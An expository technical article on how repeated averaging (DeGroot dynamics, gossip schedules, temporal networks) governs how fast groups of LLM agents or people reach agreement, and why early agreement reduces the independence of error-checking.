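# How fast groups of LLM agents reach agreement, and what early agreement does to independent error-checking

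## Repeated averaging and groups of LLM agents that revise their answers

Large language models (LLMs) often work in groups. Several agents, each a running copy of a model with its own instructions, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise, sometimes for many rounds. Such groups tend to agree eventually. The simplest mathematical account of this comes from the study of human committees. It treats revision as repeated averaging, with the speed of agreement depending on who reads whose answers.

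In a simple example, five agents check whether a program works. Three call it correct and two call it faulty. Each reads the other four verdicts and answers again, and after a round or two all five call it correct. Anyone deciding whether to run the program would want to know whether the agents agreed faster than reading each other's verdicts can explain, and whether five matching verdicts are better evidence than one.

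Real panels of LLMs also converge. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge solutions to coding problems, first blind and then after seeing one another's verdicts and short extracts of reasoning. Among the 291 solutions that Shu could follow through every round, the share with unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange, while majority-vote accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. These were the easier cases; across all 600 solutions, only 25% began with unanimous verdicts. About four fifths of the rise in unanimity also appeared when Shu asked the judges to look again without showing them their peers' responses, so contact cannot explain all of it.

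### DeGroot averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot (1974) described how a group might arrive at a common probability distribution, and noted that the same process works when each opinion is a single number. In every round each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it sees, its own included. The weights never change. Put them in a table W, the weight matrix, whose row i lists the weights that agent i gives to everyone; each row sums to 1. If x(t) is the list of opinions after t rounds, then

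x(t+1) = W x(t), and so x(t) = Wᵗ x(0).

Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, works through a group of three. Agent 1 gives a third of its weight to each member. Agent 2 splits its weight equally between itself and agent 1. Agent 3 keeps three quarters for itself and gives the rest to agent 2. The rows of W are therefore (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/4, 3/4). Agent 1 starts with the opinion 1 and the others with 0. Carrying the sums on for four rounds gives:

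| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Spread (highest minus lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.278 | 0.417 | 0.125 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.347 | 0.198 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 0.273 | 0.310 | 0.235 | 0.075 |

All three opinions approach 3/11, or about 0.273. That number is a weighted average of the starting opinions, with weights 3/11, 4/11 and 4/11 for the three agents. These weights form a list s that sums to 1 and satisfies sW = s. The sum of the opinions weighted by s therefore stays the same from round to round, so the final shared opinion equals that sum's starting value. Agent 1, which gives the most weight to the others' opinions, has the least influence here. The agents have equal influence only when the columns of W sum to 1 as well as the rows.

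Repeated averaging leads to consensus from any starting opinions if the network is strongly connected and aperiodic. Strongly connected means that a chain of readers leads from every agent to every other, and aperiodicity prevents opinions from cycling forever. In Wolitzky's example of a periodic network, agent 1 averages the opinions of the other two agents and ignores its own, while the other two copy agent 1. Opinions of (1, 0, 0) become (0, 1, 1), then return to (1, 0, 0), and keep alternating. In a strongly connected group, this cannot happen if at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion.

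### Halving time

The spread in the table falls by roughly half each round because of the eigenvalues of the weight matrix W. An eigenvalue is the factor by which W stretches or shrinks a particular pattern of opinions. One eigenvalue is always 1, and its pattern is the one in which everyone agrees. The others correspond to patterns of disagreement, each of which shrinks by its own factor every round. In Wolitzky's example those factors are 1/2 and 1/12. The second pattern is almost gone after one round, so the factor of 1/2 determines how fast the remaining spread falls.

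The second eigenvalue, written λ₂, is the largest in size among the eigenvalues other than 1. After t rounds the slowest-fading disagreement has shrunk to |λ₂|ᵗ of what it was. Setting that equal to one half gives the halving time:

halving time = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|).

The halving time is one round when λ₂ = 0.5, about 6.6 rounds when it is 0.9 and about 69 when it is 0.99. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, use this formula to test whether averaging describes LLM groups. However, the formula describes the long run. The spread in the table falls by 42% in the second round and 49% in the third, because the quicker pattern has not quite disappeared. Such departures from the long-run rate can matter in an exchange of two or three rounds.

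If each of the five agents reads all the others, keeps 60% of the weight for its own opinion and gives 10% to each peer, then λ₂ = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and disagreement halves every round. If each agent instead gives equal weight to all five opinions, λ₂ is 0 and they agree completely after one round. So when everyone reads everyone, averaging alone can produce very fast agreement, and speed by itself is not evidence of any other process. Yes-or-no verdicts can match even sooner, because they agree once every underlying opinion is on the same side of the threshold between yes and no, even if the opinions are still far apart.

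### Contacts that change from round to round

Many groups do not keep one fixed pattern of contact. Agents may speak in turn, or a coordinator may pair them differently each time. A time-varying graph is a graph of contacts whose links differ from round to round, and it needs a separate weight matrix for each round:

x(T) = W(T−1) ··· W(1) W(0) x(0).

Păun (2025), in *G Method and Finite-Time Consensus*, treats this version of the model as a theory of backward products, so named because each new matrix joins the product on the left. The powers of a single matrix have given way to a product of different ones, and such a product generally depends on the order of its factors. (Matrices whose product is the same in either order are said to commute; weight matrices usually don't.)

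The order in which agents meet can affect how closely they agree after a few rounds. Suppose agents A, B and C hold the opinions 1, 0 and 0. In one round A and B meet and both adopt their average; in another B and C do the same. If A and B meet first, the opinions become (1/2, 1/2, 0) and then (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), a spread of 1/4. If B and C meet first, nothing changes, since both hold 0. A and B then meet, which leaves (1/2, 1/2, 0), a spread of 1/2, and A's opinion has not reached C. Repeating the two rounds forever would give the same long-run rate in either order, because the products of their matrices have the same eigenvalues. But order matters in the first few rounds, and most groups of LLM agents run only a few. The matrix for a single round is also of little use by itself. When A and B meet, C is cut off, so that round's second eigenvalue is 1 and its halving time is infinite.

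Timing can also change the answer. If two agents start at 1 and 0 and take turns moving halfway towards each other, they converge on 2/3 when the agent at 0 moves first and on 1/3 when the agent at 1 does. Elboim, Peres and Peretz (2022), in *The Asynchronous DeGroot Dynamics*, study the general case, in which agents update at random moments. The agents still reach consensus, but its value depends partly on chance. When all n agents have the same number of contacts, the paper's bound on the variance of that value works out to 2/n, so timing hardly matters in a group of a thousand. For five agents the bound is 0.4, which is uninformative because the variance of a value between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25.

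A changing network can be simplified by adding up all the contacts over a period and discarding their order, which gives the aggregate graph. For A, B and C, both orders give the same aggregate graph, a line with B in the middle. Control theorists use a similar graph, the joint graph, which *Dynamic Average Consensus under Limited Control Authority and Privacy Requirements* (2014) defines as the union of all the graphs in an interval. It shows whether a link occurred but not how often. Because an aggregate graph is static, it has one second eigenvalue and one predicted halving time for any given choice of weights.

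Some schedules do better than that prediction, and others do worse. By Păun's result, eight agents linked like the corners of a cube can reach their exact average in three steps. *Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling* (2019) points out that if some contacts are much weaker than others, a group may fail to agree even when every pair stays in contact forever.

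### Multi-agent debate

The best-known procedure for making LLM agents revise their answers is multi-agent debate. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) set out its basic form in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model first answer a question independently. Each agent then receives a prompt containing the other agents' answers and reasoning and asking for an updated response. This step repeats for a few rounds. In the version that later studies follow, a majority vote over the final answers decides the group's answer.

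Du and colleagues mostly had three agents debate for two rounds, using a version of GPT-3.5. On arithmetic problems, debate got 81.8% right, against 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote without debate. On a hundred grade-school mathematics problems, debate got 85.0% right, a single agent 77.0% and a majority vote 81.0%. With that few problems, debate's four-point lead over voting is within the margins of error. Rewording one sentence of the prompt changed how fast the agents agreed. When the wording made them hold on to their own answers longer, they converged more slowly and gave better final answers. Du and colleagues also reported that debates typically converged on a single answer, which the agents confidently affirmed even when it was wrong.

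Du and colleagues compare using several agents to solving a geometry problem by two routes or checking a biographical fact against several sources, where a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in another. Suppose each of five agents judges a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is then wrong about 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% for a single agent. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and all five agents agree, the odds that their answer is correct are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If only one agent judges the question and the other four copy it, the odds are 4 to 1, even though all five still agree.

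### Speed, destination and independence

The five agents' agreement therefore has three properties that need separate measurements.

Speed of agreement is how many rounds the group takes: the halving time where opinions are numbers, or the share of unanimous groups after each round where they are verdicts. The measurement has to cover the whole group. Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026), in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, placed 50 agents in a ring and asked each to estimate a time of day after seeing its neighbours' estimates. In all 20 trials in which the model (gpt-5-mini) used more than minimal reasoning effort, neighbours ended close together while the panel as a whole still spread around the entire clock. Anyone who checked only neighbouring agents would have recorded a consensus that did not exist. (DeGroot's theorem is safe here, since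 it concerns opinions on a line and a clock face is a circle.)

Even in DeGroot's model, how fast a group agrees does not determine what it agrees on. If every agent uses the same row of weights, the group always agrees after one round, but the consensus can fall anywhere between the lowest and highest starting opinions, depending on the weights. Speed and outcome are even less connected in LLM groups. Yazici and colleagues found that the second eigenvalue predicted their agents' halving times well, but the predicted consensus, sorted into for, neutral or against, was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. One reason is that the agents do not strictly average. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) observed models moving outside the range of the opinions they were shown.

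Whether the answer a group converges on is correct varies by task. Shu's judges became nearly unanimous with almost no change in accuracy, but they were already right more than 90% of the time on the cases compared, so they had little room to improve. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), with three agents and 50 difficult science questions, accuracy and unanimity rose together and levelled off at about the fourth round.

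Averaging cannot make agents' errors more independent, that is, less likely to fall on the same questions. In DeGroot's model, every later opinion is a mixture of the starting opinions, so the final agreement contains no new evidence. According to Wolitzky, if the starting opinions are independent and unbiased estimates, the consensus of a growing network approaches the truth exactly when the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. The later rounds only pool the first answers, so the group's accuracy comes from the independence of those answers.

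Error correlation is the degree to which agents are wrong on the same questions, beyond chance. It can be converted into an effective number of checkers, which is how many fully independent checkers would be as reliable as the group. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, estimated this number for groups of three agents on questions where the agents initially disagreed. After twelve rounds of debate, the effective number was between 1.02 and 1.07. When the agents instead reconsidered alone for twelve rounds, it was between 1.70 and 2.10.

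## Contact schedules that reach agreement faster than the aggregate graph predicts

Contacts made in a well-chosen order can bring a group to agreement sooner than its aggregate graph predicts. There are three ways to calculate that prediction, and they give different speeds for the same graph. The first averages the weight matrices of the separate rounds and applies this time-averaged matrix in every round. The second has every agent average with all its neighbours in the aggregate graph at once, in every round (all-neighbours averaging). The third keeps every link on continuously at reduced strength, so that opinions move together gradually instead of jumping (always-on links).

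The comparison also depends on whether one counts rounds or messages. Engineers have long counted them separately when studying gossip, in which small sets of sensors in a network repeatedly average their values. *Order-Optimal Consensus through Randomized Path Averaging* (Bénézit, Dimakis and colleagues, 2008) compares methods for n sensors on a grid. If only neighbouring sensors average, both counts grow as n². If distant pairs can average too, the number of rounds grows only as n, but the number of messages still grows as n^1.5 because each exchange has to be relayed across about √n sensors.

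### Eight agents and three bits

Eight agents have three-bit labels, from 000 to 111. In round 1, each agent meets the one whose label differs from its own only in the first bit, so 000 meets 100 and 001 meets 101, and both adopt the midpoint of their opinions. Round 2 does the same with the second bit and round 3 with the third. Each round has four meetings, and the twelve pairs that meet form the edges of a cube.

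Suppose agent 000 starts with opinion 1 and every other agent starts with 0. After round 1, agents 000 and 100 hold 1/2. After round 2, four agents hold 1/4, and after round 3 all eight hold 1/8. Every other agent's starting opinion spreads in the same way, so each agent ends with the sum of one eighth of every starting opinion, which is the exact average.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2012) prove in *Finite-time Convergent Gossiping* that eight agents need at least twelve midpoint meetings to all reach the average of their starting opinions. Each meeting at most halves the weight an agent's opinion gives to its own starting value. That weight has to fall from 1 to 1/8, so every agent needs at least three meetings. Each meeting involves two agents, so eight agents need at least twelve in total. Any procedure confined to the cube's links also needs at least three rounds, because opposite corners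 are three links apart.

The aggregate graph predicts the slowest agreement on the cube when every agent whose label begins with 0 holds opinion 1 and every agent whose label begins with 1 holds opinion 0. Each agent then disagrees with only one of its three neighbours.

With the time-averaged matrix, an agent keeps half the weight for itself and gives one sixth to each neighbour. Agents at 1 move to 5/6 and agents at 0 move to 1/6, so the gap shrinks to 2/3. This factor of 2/3 is the matrix's second eigenvalue, so the gap halves every 1.7 rounds. After three rounds, 8/27 of the gap remains, or about 30%.

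With all-neighbours averaging, each agent gives a weight of 1/4 to its own opinion and to that of each of its three neighbours. Each round uses all twelve links and halves the gap, so three rounds take 36 meetings and leave 1/8 of the gap. Changing the weight on the links would not help, because a smaller weight closes the gap more slowly and a larger one makes opinions overshoot when an agent disagrees with all three neighbours.

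If links are always on and each opinion moves towards each neighbour's at a rate of half the gap between them per unit of time, 1/e of the disagreement (about 37%) is left after one unit. One unit is the time the schedule takes to use every link once.

| Procedure | Rounds | Meetings | Slowest disagreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit per round, in turn | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Time-averaged matrix | 3 | 36 if run literally | 8/27 |
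| All-neighbours averaging | 1 | 12 | 1/2 |
| All-neighbours averaging | 3 | 36 | 1/8 |
| Always-on links | time of 3 rounds | equivalent to 12 | 0.37 |
| Everyone averages with everyone | 1 | 28 | 0 |

After three rounds, the schedule has brought the group closer to agreement than any of the three predictions from the cube. If the aim is the fewest rounds and the number of messages doesn't matter, the best choice is to let every agent read every other agent instead of using the cube. The schedule does badly if it stops after two rounds, because it has not yet reduced a disagreement along the third bit, whereas all-neighbours averaging has cut it to a quarter. Many LLM debates run for two rounds, and on this schedule such a group would look slower than its aggregate graph predicts.

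All the procedures in the table lead to the same final opinion, the plain average, and differ only in speed.

### Why taking contacts in turn helps

Each round multiplies the gap along the first bit by some factor. The factor is 0 in the round that pairs agents across that bit and 1 in the other two rounds. The schedule multiplies the three factors, and 0 × 1 × 1 is 0. The time-averaged matrix first averages them, to 2/3, and then multiplies that number by itself three times. A product of non-negative numbers is never larger than the same power of their average, so here the schedule can't do worse than its time-averaged matrix. (The argument relies on the rounds of the cube schedule commuting.)

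The size of the gain depends on how far agents move when they meet. Suppose each gives its partner 40% of the weight instead of half. One pass through the three bits then leaves 20% of the slowest-fading disagreement, against 39% under the time-averaged matrix. If each gives its partner 10%, the figures are 80% and 81%, so the order of contacts hardly matters. As the steps get smaller, the process approaches gradual diffusion, where a theorem about pairwise contacts shows that a schedule has no advantage over links that are always active. Agents that mostly keep their own answers would therefore lose most of the benefit.

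With the same jumps available, a poor order can prevent agreement. If the agents alternate between the first and second bits and never use the third, they split into two groups of four. Each group agrees internally after two rounds but has no contact with the other. The aggregate graph of the contacts that took place would show this split, but someone who calculated a halving time from the full cube of permitted contacts would wrongly expect all eight agents to agree.

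Using every link does not guarantee perfect agreement either. Suppose the agents use each of the same twelve links once, but agent 000 has its three meetings before any other pair meets. The aggregate graph is still the one that gave perfect agreement, but agent 000's final opinion is now one eighth its own starting opinion and seven eighths those of its three neighbours. The other four agents' opinions had no time to reach it.

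### Contacts in random order

Now suppose the group draws the bit at random in each round, with repeats allowed. It reaches agreement exactly when all three bits have been drawn, which takes 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 5.5 rounds on average, or 22 meetings. The chance that three rounds are enough is only 2 in 9.

The chance that a particular bit has not come up after three rounds is (2/3)³ = 8/27, the same as the time-averaged matrix gives. In any single run, the gap along that bit is either unchanged or zero, and 8/27 is the average fraction of the gap that remains across runs.

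*Gossip Algorithms for Distributed Signal Processing* (Dimakis, Kar and colleagues, 2010) gives a general theorem for groups that draw each round's contacts independently of earlier rounds, where the agents in contact all adopt the average of their opinions. The expected matrix, E[W], is the probability-weighted average of the possible weight matrices. Expected opinions after t rounds are E[W]ᵗ x(0), where x(0) is the vector of initial opinions. The second eigenvalue λ₂ of E[W] also controls how long individual runs take to reach agreement.

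The proof of the upper bound is short. Repeating a round of exact averaging straight away changes nothing, so W² = W. It follows that the expected squared disagreement after a round is at most λ₂ times what it was before, and after t rounds at most λ₂ᵗ times. The probability that more than a share ε of the original disagreement survives is therefore at most λ₂ᵗ/ε². Requiring this probability to be no more than ε gives

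t = 3 ln(1/ε) / ln(1/λ₂).

Dimakis and colleagues add a lower bound of the same order, so when contacts are drawn independently, the expected matrix determines the averaging time up to a constant factor. For the random-bit group, with λ₂ = 2/3 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives an upper bound of 35 rounds, while the true figure is 15. Applying the time-averaged matrix would take 12. A schedule can therefore depart from the aggregate prediction by more than a constant factor only if later contacts depend on earlier ones, as they do when a group works through the bits without repeating any.

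Against the stricter benchmark of always-on links, random timing by itself never speeds up agreement. *Edge-averaging dynamics on finite graphs* (2026) models opinions in a social network by giving each link its own random clock. When the clock rings, the two agents at the ends of the link adopt their midpoint. *Cutoff for the Averaging process on the hypercube and complete bipartite graphs* (Caputo, Quattropani and Sau, 2022) shows that each agent's opinion, averaged over many runs, exactly follows the always-on version with links at half strength. The expected disagreement in actual runs is at least as large as in that version, because averaging over runs cancels differences that each run contains.

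How much random timing slows agreement depends on the graph. On a cube with 2ᵐ agents, Caputo and colleagues find that it adds almost no time compared with always-on links. Both need about ½ ln m units of time, plus a constant, where each link is used once per unit on average. The bit-by-bit schedule reaches agreement after using each link exactly once.

Random timing slows agreement more when any two agents can meet. In *A phase transition for repeated averages*, Chatterjee, Diaconis and colleagues (2019) draw a random pair from the whole group at each step. The expected squared disagreement shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(n−1) per meeting, so for eight agents about 16% of it is left after twelve meetings, which corresponds to roughly 40% of the disagreement before squaring.

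In a large group where one agent starts at 1 and the others at 0, the total absolute disagreement collapses at around (n/2) log₂ n random meetings, the same number the best schedule needs. But the collapse is gradual. For 1,024 agents, the best schedule reaches exact agreement in 5,120 meetings. By the limiting formula of Chatterjee and colleagues, random pairs still have about half the disagreement left at that point and need about 8,400 meetings to reduce it to 2%. With always-on links, less than 1% would remain after the equivalent of 5,120 meetings.

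### Exact agreement in larger groups

Repeated averaging normally approaches agreement without reaching it exactly. A sequence of contacts has finite-time consensus if it reaches exact agreement after a fixed number of rounds. *On graphs with finite-time consensus and their use in gradient tracking* (Nguyen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines this using weight matrices whose rows and columns each sum to 1 and whose product has 1/n in every position, where n is the number of agents. Each agent therefore ends with the average of all the starting opinions.

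The one-peer exponential graph can reach exact agreement with one-way reading. *Exponential Graph is Provably Efficient for Decentralized Deep Training* (Ying, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) places n agents in a circle. In round 1, each agent averages its opinion with that of the agent one place ahead. The distance then doubles each round, to two places, then four, and so on. Each opinion is the average of two consecutive starting opinions after round 1, four after round 2, and eight after round 3. When n is a power of 2, every agent holds the exact average of all the starting opinions after log₂ n rounds.

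In the static exponential graph, each agent reads all those peers in every round and gives each of them the same weight as itself. Ying and colleagues prove that the graph's spectral gap, which is 1 minus the second eigenvalue, is 2/(1 + log₂ n) when n is even. The cube has the same gap when each agent averages with all its neighbours. For 1,024 agents the second eigenvalue is 9/11, so 13% of the slowest-shrinking component of disagreement remains after ten rounds. The one-peer version reaches full agreement in those ten rounds with a tenth as much reading.

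This ratio barely changes with group size. On a cube of 2ᵐ agents, m rounds of all-neighbours averaging leave (1 − 2/(m+1))ᵐ of the slowest disagreement, and m rounds of the time-averaged matrix leave (1 − 1/m)ᵐ. As the group grows, these fractions approach 14% and 37%. The schedule improves on both predictions by removing the remaining disagreement in the same m rounds. It also uses fewer messages than all-neighbours averaging, and this saving increases with group size.

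Nguyen and colleagues prove that the one-peer rounds give the exact average in any order, as long as each occurs once. Ying and colleagues note that drawing the rounds with repeats generally fails to give the exact average, for the same reason as with the three bits.

Agents with random partners can still agree quickly if the choice of partners is wide enough. In *Communication-Efficient Topologies for Decentralized Learning with O(1) Consensus Rate*, Song, Li and colleagues (2022) place agents in a circle and pick one random distance each round, and every agent reads the peer that far away. When all distances are equally likely, the expected squared disagreement at least halves every round, whatever the group's size, but no fixed number of rounds guarantees that it reaches zero. This agrees with the theorem on random gossip, because the aggregate graph links every pair of agents and averaging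 with its expected matrix is also fast.

A fixed graph can also produce exact agreement. Nguyen and colleagues list one example, the de Bruijn graph, in which reading is one-way. With eight agents labelled by three binary digits, agent abc averages the opinions of bc0 and bc1 in every round, and after three rounds everyone holds the exact average. The second eigenvalue is a poor guide to the first few rounds on a one-way graph like this. Here it is 0, which would suggest immediate agreement rather than agreement after three rounds.

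### Groups that are not a power of two

Five agents cannot reach their exact average through midpoint meetings alone. The exact average gives each starting opinion a weight of 1/5, but after any number of midpoint meetings, every weight is a whole number divided by a power of 2, and 1/5 cannot be written that way. For the same reason, the one-peer exponential graph cannot give five agents their exact average either.

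Shi and colleagues show that any group can reach exact agreement in finite time if one agent may move to the midpoint between its value and its partner's while the partner stays put. For five agents, this takes twelve individual updates. The agreed number is a weighted average of the starting values, and each weight is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. The five weights therefore cannot all be 1/5, so some agents influence the result more than others.

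The agents need unequal weights to reach the exact average. *Beyond Exponential Graph* (Takezawa, Sato and colleagues, 2023) uses such weights in the Base-(k+1) graph, a contact schedule in which each agent contacts at most k others per round. The schedule works for any number of agents, n, and reaches the exact average in at most 2 log_{k+1}(n) + 2 rounds.

Five agents with one contact each per round take five rounds to agree. Agents 1 to 4 first reach the average of their four opinions in two rounds. In round 3, agents 4 and 5 meet, and each gives 4/5 of the weight to the other's opinion. Agents 1 to 4 then repeat their first two rounds. For example, suppose the first four agents start at 1 and the fifth starts at 0. After round 3, agent 5 holds 0.8, the average of all five starting opinions, and agent 4 holds 0.2. Agents 1 to 4 hold 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, which also average 0.8, so two more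 rounds bring all four to 0.8.

Nguyen and colleagues object that Takezawa and colleagues give only numerical evidence, and no theoretical justification, for exact agreement at every group size, though the five-agent case is easy to check by hand, as above. Nguyen and colleagues' own construction, the p-peer hyper-cuboid, is based instead on factorising the group's size. Twenty agents can agree in three rounds by meeting in pairs, in pairs again and then in fives, or in two rounds by meeting in pairs and then in tens. A group whose size is prime, such as five, can't be divided this way, so every agent has to read every other agent. Păun gives a similar result for the DeGroot model itself, in which a group whose size is a product of t factors can, under certain conditions, average exactly in t steps.

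Exact schedules save very few meetings in small groups. The five-agent sequence needs nine meetings over five rounds, not counting meetings that change nothing, while letting all five agents read one another takes ten meetings in one round. But with 1,024 agents, full contact needs more than half a million meetings, and a schedule of pairs needs 5,120.

### Built for training models

Ying, Takezawa, Song, Nguyen and their colleagues designed or studied these sequences for distributed model training, not for studying opinions. There, many computers train copies of one neural network on different data and regularly average the copies' parameters. Communication takes time and bandwidth, so an engineer wants each computer to contact few others while keeping the copies' parameters similar.

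Ying and colleagues tested this on image classification with 32 servers and 256 graphics processors. The one-peer exponential graph reached 76.30% accuracy in 1.5 hours, while the static version took 2.5 hours to reach 76.28%. Random pairing also took 1.5 hours but reached 75.83%, so the structured order improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point in the same time. Nguyen and colleagues later questioned Ying and colleagues' proof about training speed, because its step size may violate the proof's own conditions. The exact-averaging result does not depend on that proof, and Nguyen and colleagues proved the result again by a different method.

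Exact schedules can be impossible to achieve, even in a data centre. Fainman and Vlaski (2025), in *On the Convergence of Decentralized Stochastic Gradient-Tracking with Finite-Time Consensus*, attribute this to imperfect knowledge of the network, limits on the schedule's length, and numerical instability. They analyse how using approximate schedules instead affects training.

With LLM agents, the weights are uncertain. Software that averages parameters can apply a weight of exactly 1/2 or 4/5, but rewording a prompt, as Du and colleagues did, gives much less precise control, and the models Dhayalkar studied did not always average. The five-agent sequence would be especially hard to carry out because agent 4 has to abandon a view it shares with three others, move most of the way to the lone dissenter's, and then return.

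## When the timing of contacts slows agreement down

When researchers run averaging on recorded sequences of human contacts, opinions usually converge more slowly than on the aggregate graph. Designers chose the order of contacts in the schedules that produce agreement faster than the aggregate graph does.

Masuda, Klemm and Eguíluz (2013), in *Temporal Networks*, explain much of this slowdown with a model in which only one pair of agents is in contact at a time. During a contact, each agent's opinion moves toward the other's at a rate equal to the gap between them. They compare this with links that are always on but share the strength of a single link, so two links each run at half strength.

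### From one contact to a rate of agreement

Since both opinions move, a contact of length τ leaves e^(−2τ) of the gap. Each agent has then moved by a fraction

α(τ) = (1 − e^(−2τ))/2

of the original gap. For a very short contact α is close to τ, and for a long one it approaches 1/2, the midpoint.

Let M* be the matrix of the always-on process. Each pattern of disagreement has an eigenvalue μ* of M*, which lies between −2 and 0, and always-on links multiply that pattern by e^(μ*τ) in time τ. Now suppose the group picks one link at random and keeps only that link on for time τ. Averaged over the possible picks, the same pattern shrinks to 1 + α(τ)μ* of its size. The steady rate μ̂ that would have the same effect satisfies e^(μ̂τ) = 1 + α(τ)μ*, so

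μ̂ = (1/τ) ln[1 + α(τ)μ*].

A rate closer to zero means slower agreement, and μ̂ is always closer to zero than μ* when there is more than one link. Plotting the remaining disagreement against μ* shows why. Always-on links give the curve e^(μ*τ), which bends upwards, and random contacts give a straight line. The two meet at μ* = 0 and μ* = −2. Between those points the line lies above the curve, so random contacts leave more disagreement.

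Masuda and colleagues work through an example with three agents in a line, with links A–B and B–C. The eigenvalues are −0.5 and −1.5, and the slower pattern has A and C on opposite sides of B. If each contact lasts one unit of time, α is 0.432 and a random contact leaves 78.4% of that pattern on average. The rate μ̂ is then −0.244 instead of −0.5, the slower eigenvalue, so the pattern takes 2.8 units of time to halve instead of 1.4.

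Some of that delay occurs because random draws can pick A–B twice in a row and leave C out. Alternating between the two links avoids this. The table shows the share of the slowest-fading disagreement that remains after two units of time. The share is calculated from the long-run rate for alternating links and averaged over runs for random draws.

| Length of each contact | Links always on | A–B and B–C in turn | Random link each time |
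|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 41.3% | 61.4% |
| 0.5 | 36.8% | 37.9% | 50.3% |
| 0.1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 39.6% |

In a large network where no agent has a sizeable share of all the links, the formula simplifies, and random contacts behave like the always-on process with every rate multiplied by (1 − e^(−2τ))/(2τ), where τ is the contact length. This factor is 0.91 for contacts of length 0.1, 0.43 for length 1 and 0.10 for length 5.

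The map describes opinions averaged over many runs, which understate the disagreement within each run. *Distributed Agreement on Activity Driven Networks* (Ogura, Tagawa and Masuda, 2018) bounds the disagreement within runs for networks in which active agents pick random partners. The bound uses the average of e^(−2τL), where L is the matrix of a single round's contacts. For the three agents with contacts of length 1, it guarantees only that each contact reduces the expected squared disagreement to at most 75% of its previous value, whereas squaring the figure for averaged opinions would suggest 61%.

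### Why the order of contacts matters

When agent A meets agent B before B meets agent C, A's opinion can reach C through B in that sequence of meetings, but C's opinion cannot reach A. When both links are active together, influence travels in both directions at the same time.

The matrices for the two contacts, M₁ and M₂, do not commute. If they did, e^(τM₁)e^(τM₂) would equal e^(τ(M₁+M₂)), the always-on result, and taking the links in turn would not slow agreement. The leading correction depends on M₁M₂ − M₂M₁ and is proportional to τ² for each pair of contacts. A fixed period contains about 1/τ such pairs, so the total correction approaches zero as contacts get shorter. This is why the bottom row of the table shows no difference between the first two columns.

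Long contacts also waste time, because keeping A and B in contact after they agree changes nothing. When contacts are very long, each pass through A–B and then B–C leaves a quarter of the disagreement, however long the pass lasts. Keeping both links on for the same time would remove nearly all of it.

Agreement is generally no faster when each link is used once, in any order, than when all links are always on. Masuda and colleagues state that this always holds, and it did for every such sequence they tested on two artificial networks of 500 agents and two sets of recorded contacts. But their argument compares two links at a time, and longer sequences can be exceptions, at least when a pair can appear more than once, as they allow. Suppose A meets B twice in a row, then B meets C, then C meets A, and each contact closes 80% of the gap. This sequence is faster than always-on links, because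 in the long run each pass leaves 4% of the disagreement, while always-on links, with A–B at double strength, leave 9%.

The eight-agent schedule that pairs agents one bit at a time looks like a larger exception, but it isn't one. Its rounds commute, so by this comparison it ties. When each agent gives its partner 40% of the weight, always-on links with the same contact time leave 20% of the slowest disagreement, exactly as one pass of the schedule does. The schedule's advantage is over the time-averaged matrix, applied in discrete rounds. (An exact midpoint would need an infinitely long contact in the continuous model, and always-on links given that much time would reach full agreement too.)

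The time-averaged matrix gives the same figures as the random-link column of the table. Alternating between A–B and B–C leaves 41% of the disagreement, which is less than the 61% predicted by the time-averaged matrix but more than the 37% predicted by the always-on matrix. The time-averaged matrix is the more natural comparison for agents that revise in separate rounds, but claims that timing "slows agreement" are usually based on a comparison with the always-on matrix.

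### Averaging on recorded human contacts

Masuda and colleagues used two recorded data sets, one from phones carried by 104 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one from sensors worn by 112 people at a conference. In both, agreement was slower with the real order of contacts than on the aggregate network, at every contact length they tried. They had first removed a conference attendee with only two recorded contacts, because one nearly isolated person can determine how fast the whole group agrees.

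Real contact sequences may slow agreement because human contacts come in bursts, or because people arrive and leave. Li and Dankowicz (2018), in *Impact of temporal network structures on the speed of consensus formation*, separated these possibilities using sensor records from a conference, a high school and a hospital. They ran pairwise averaging on the contacts in their real order and on two aggregate networks, one that weighted each link by its number of contacts and one that counted all links equally. Agreement was slowest in the real order and fastest on the unweighted network. The weighted network was slower than the unweighted one because many of its meetings were between the same few pairs.

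Li and Dankowicz then shuffled the times of the contacts. A shuffle that kept each person's first and last appearance fixed destroyed the bursts but barely changed the speed of agreement. When contacts could move anywhere in the recording, agreement became much faster. They conclude that the speed depends on when people are present and hardly at all on burstiness. A late arrival brings in a fresh opinion after the others have begun to agree, and someone who leaves early keeps an old one. On this basis they dispute Masuda's earlier finding that randomising the order of contacts speeds up agreement. They argue that Masuda's shuffle helped by stretching everyone's stay to the full recording.

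Contacts may still have influence after they end. *Opinion dynamics on tie-decay networks* (Sugishita, Porter and colleagues, 2021) models this by having each contact strengthen a tie, which then fades exponentially. Across six data sets and three rates of fading, agreement was always faster on the aggregate network than with the real sequence of contacts. Shuffling often sped agreement up and never significantly slowed it. The shuffle that most often made no difference kept the first and last contact on every link and rearranged the gaps between contacts. Sugishita and colleagues suggest that irregular gaps partly explain the slowdown, but the shuffling results fit Li and Dankowicz's explanation at least as well.

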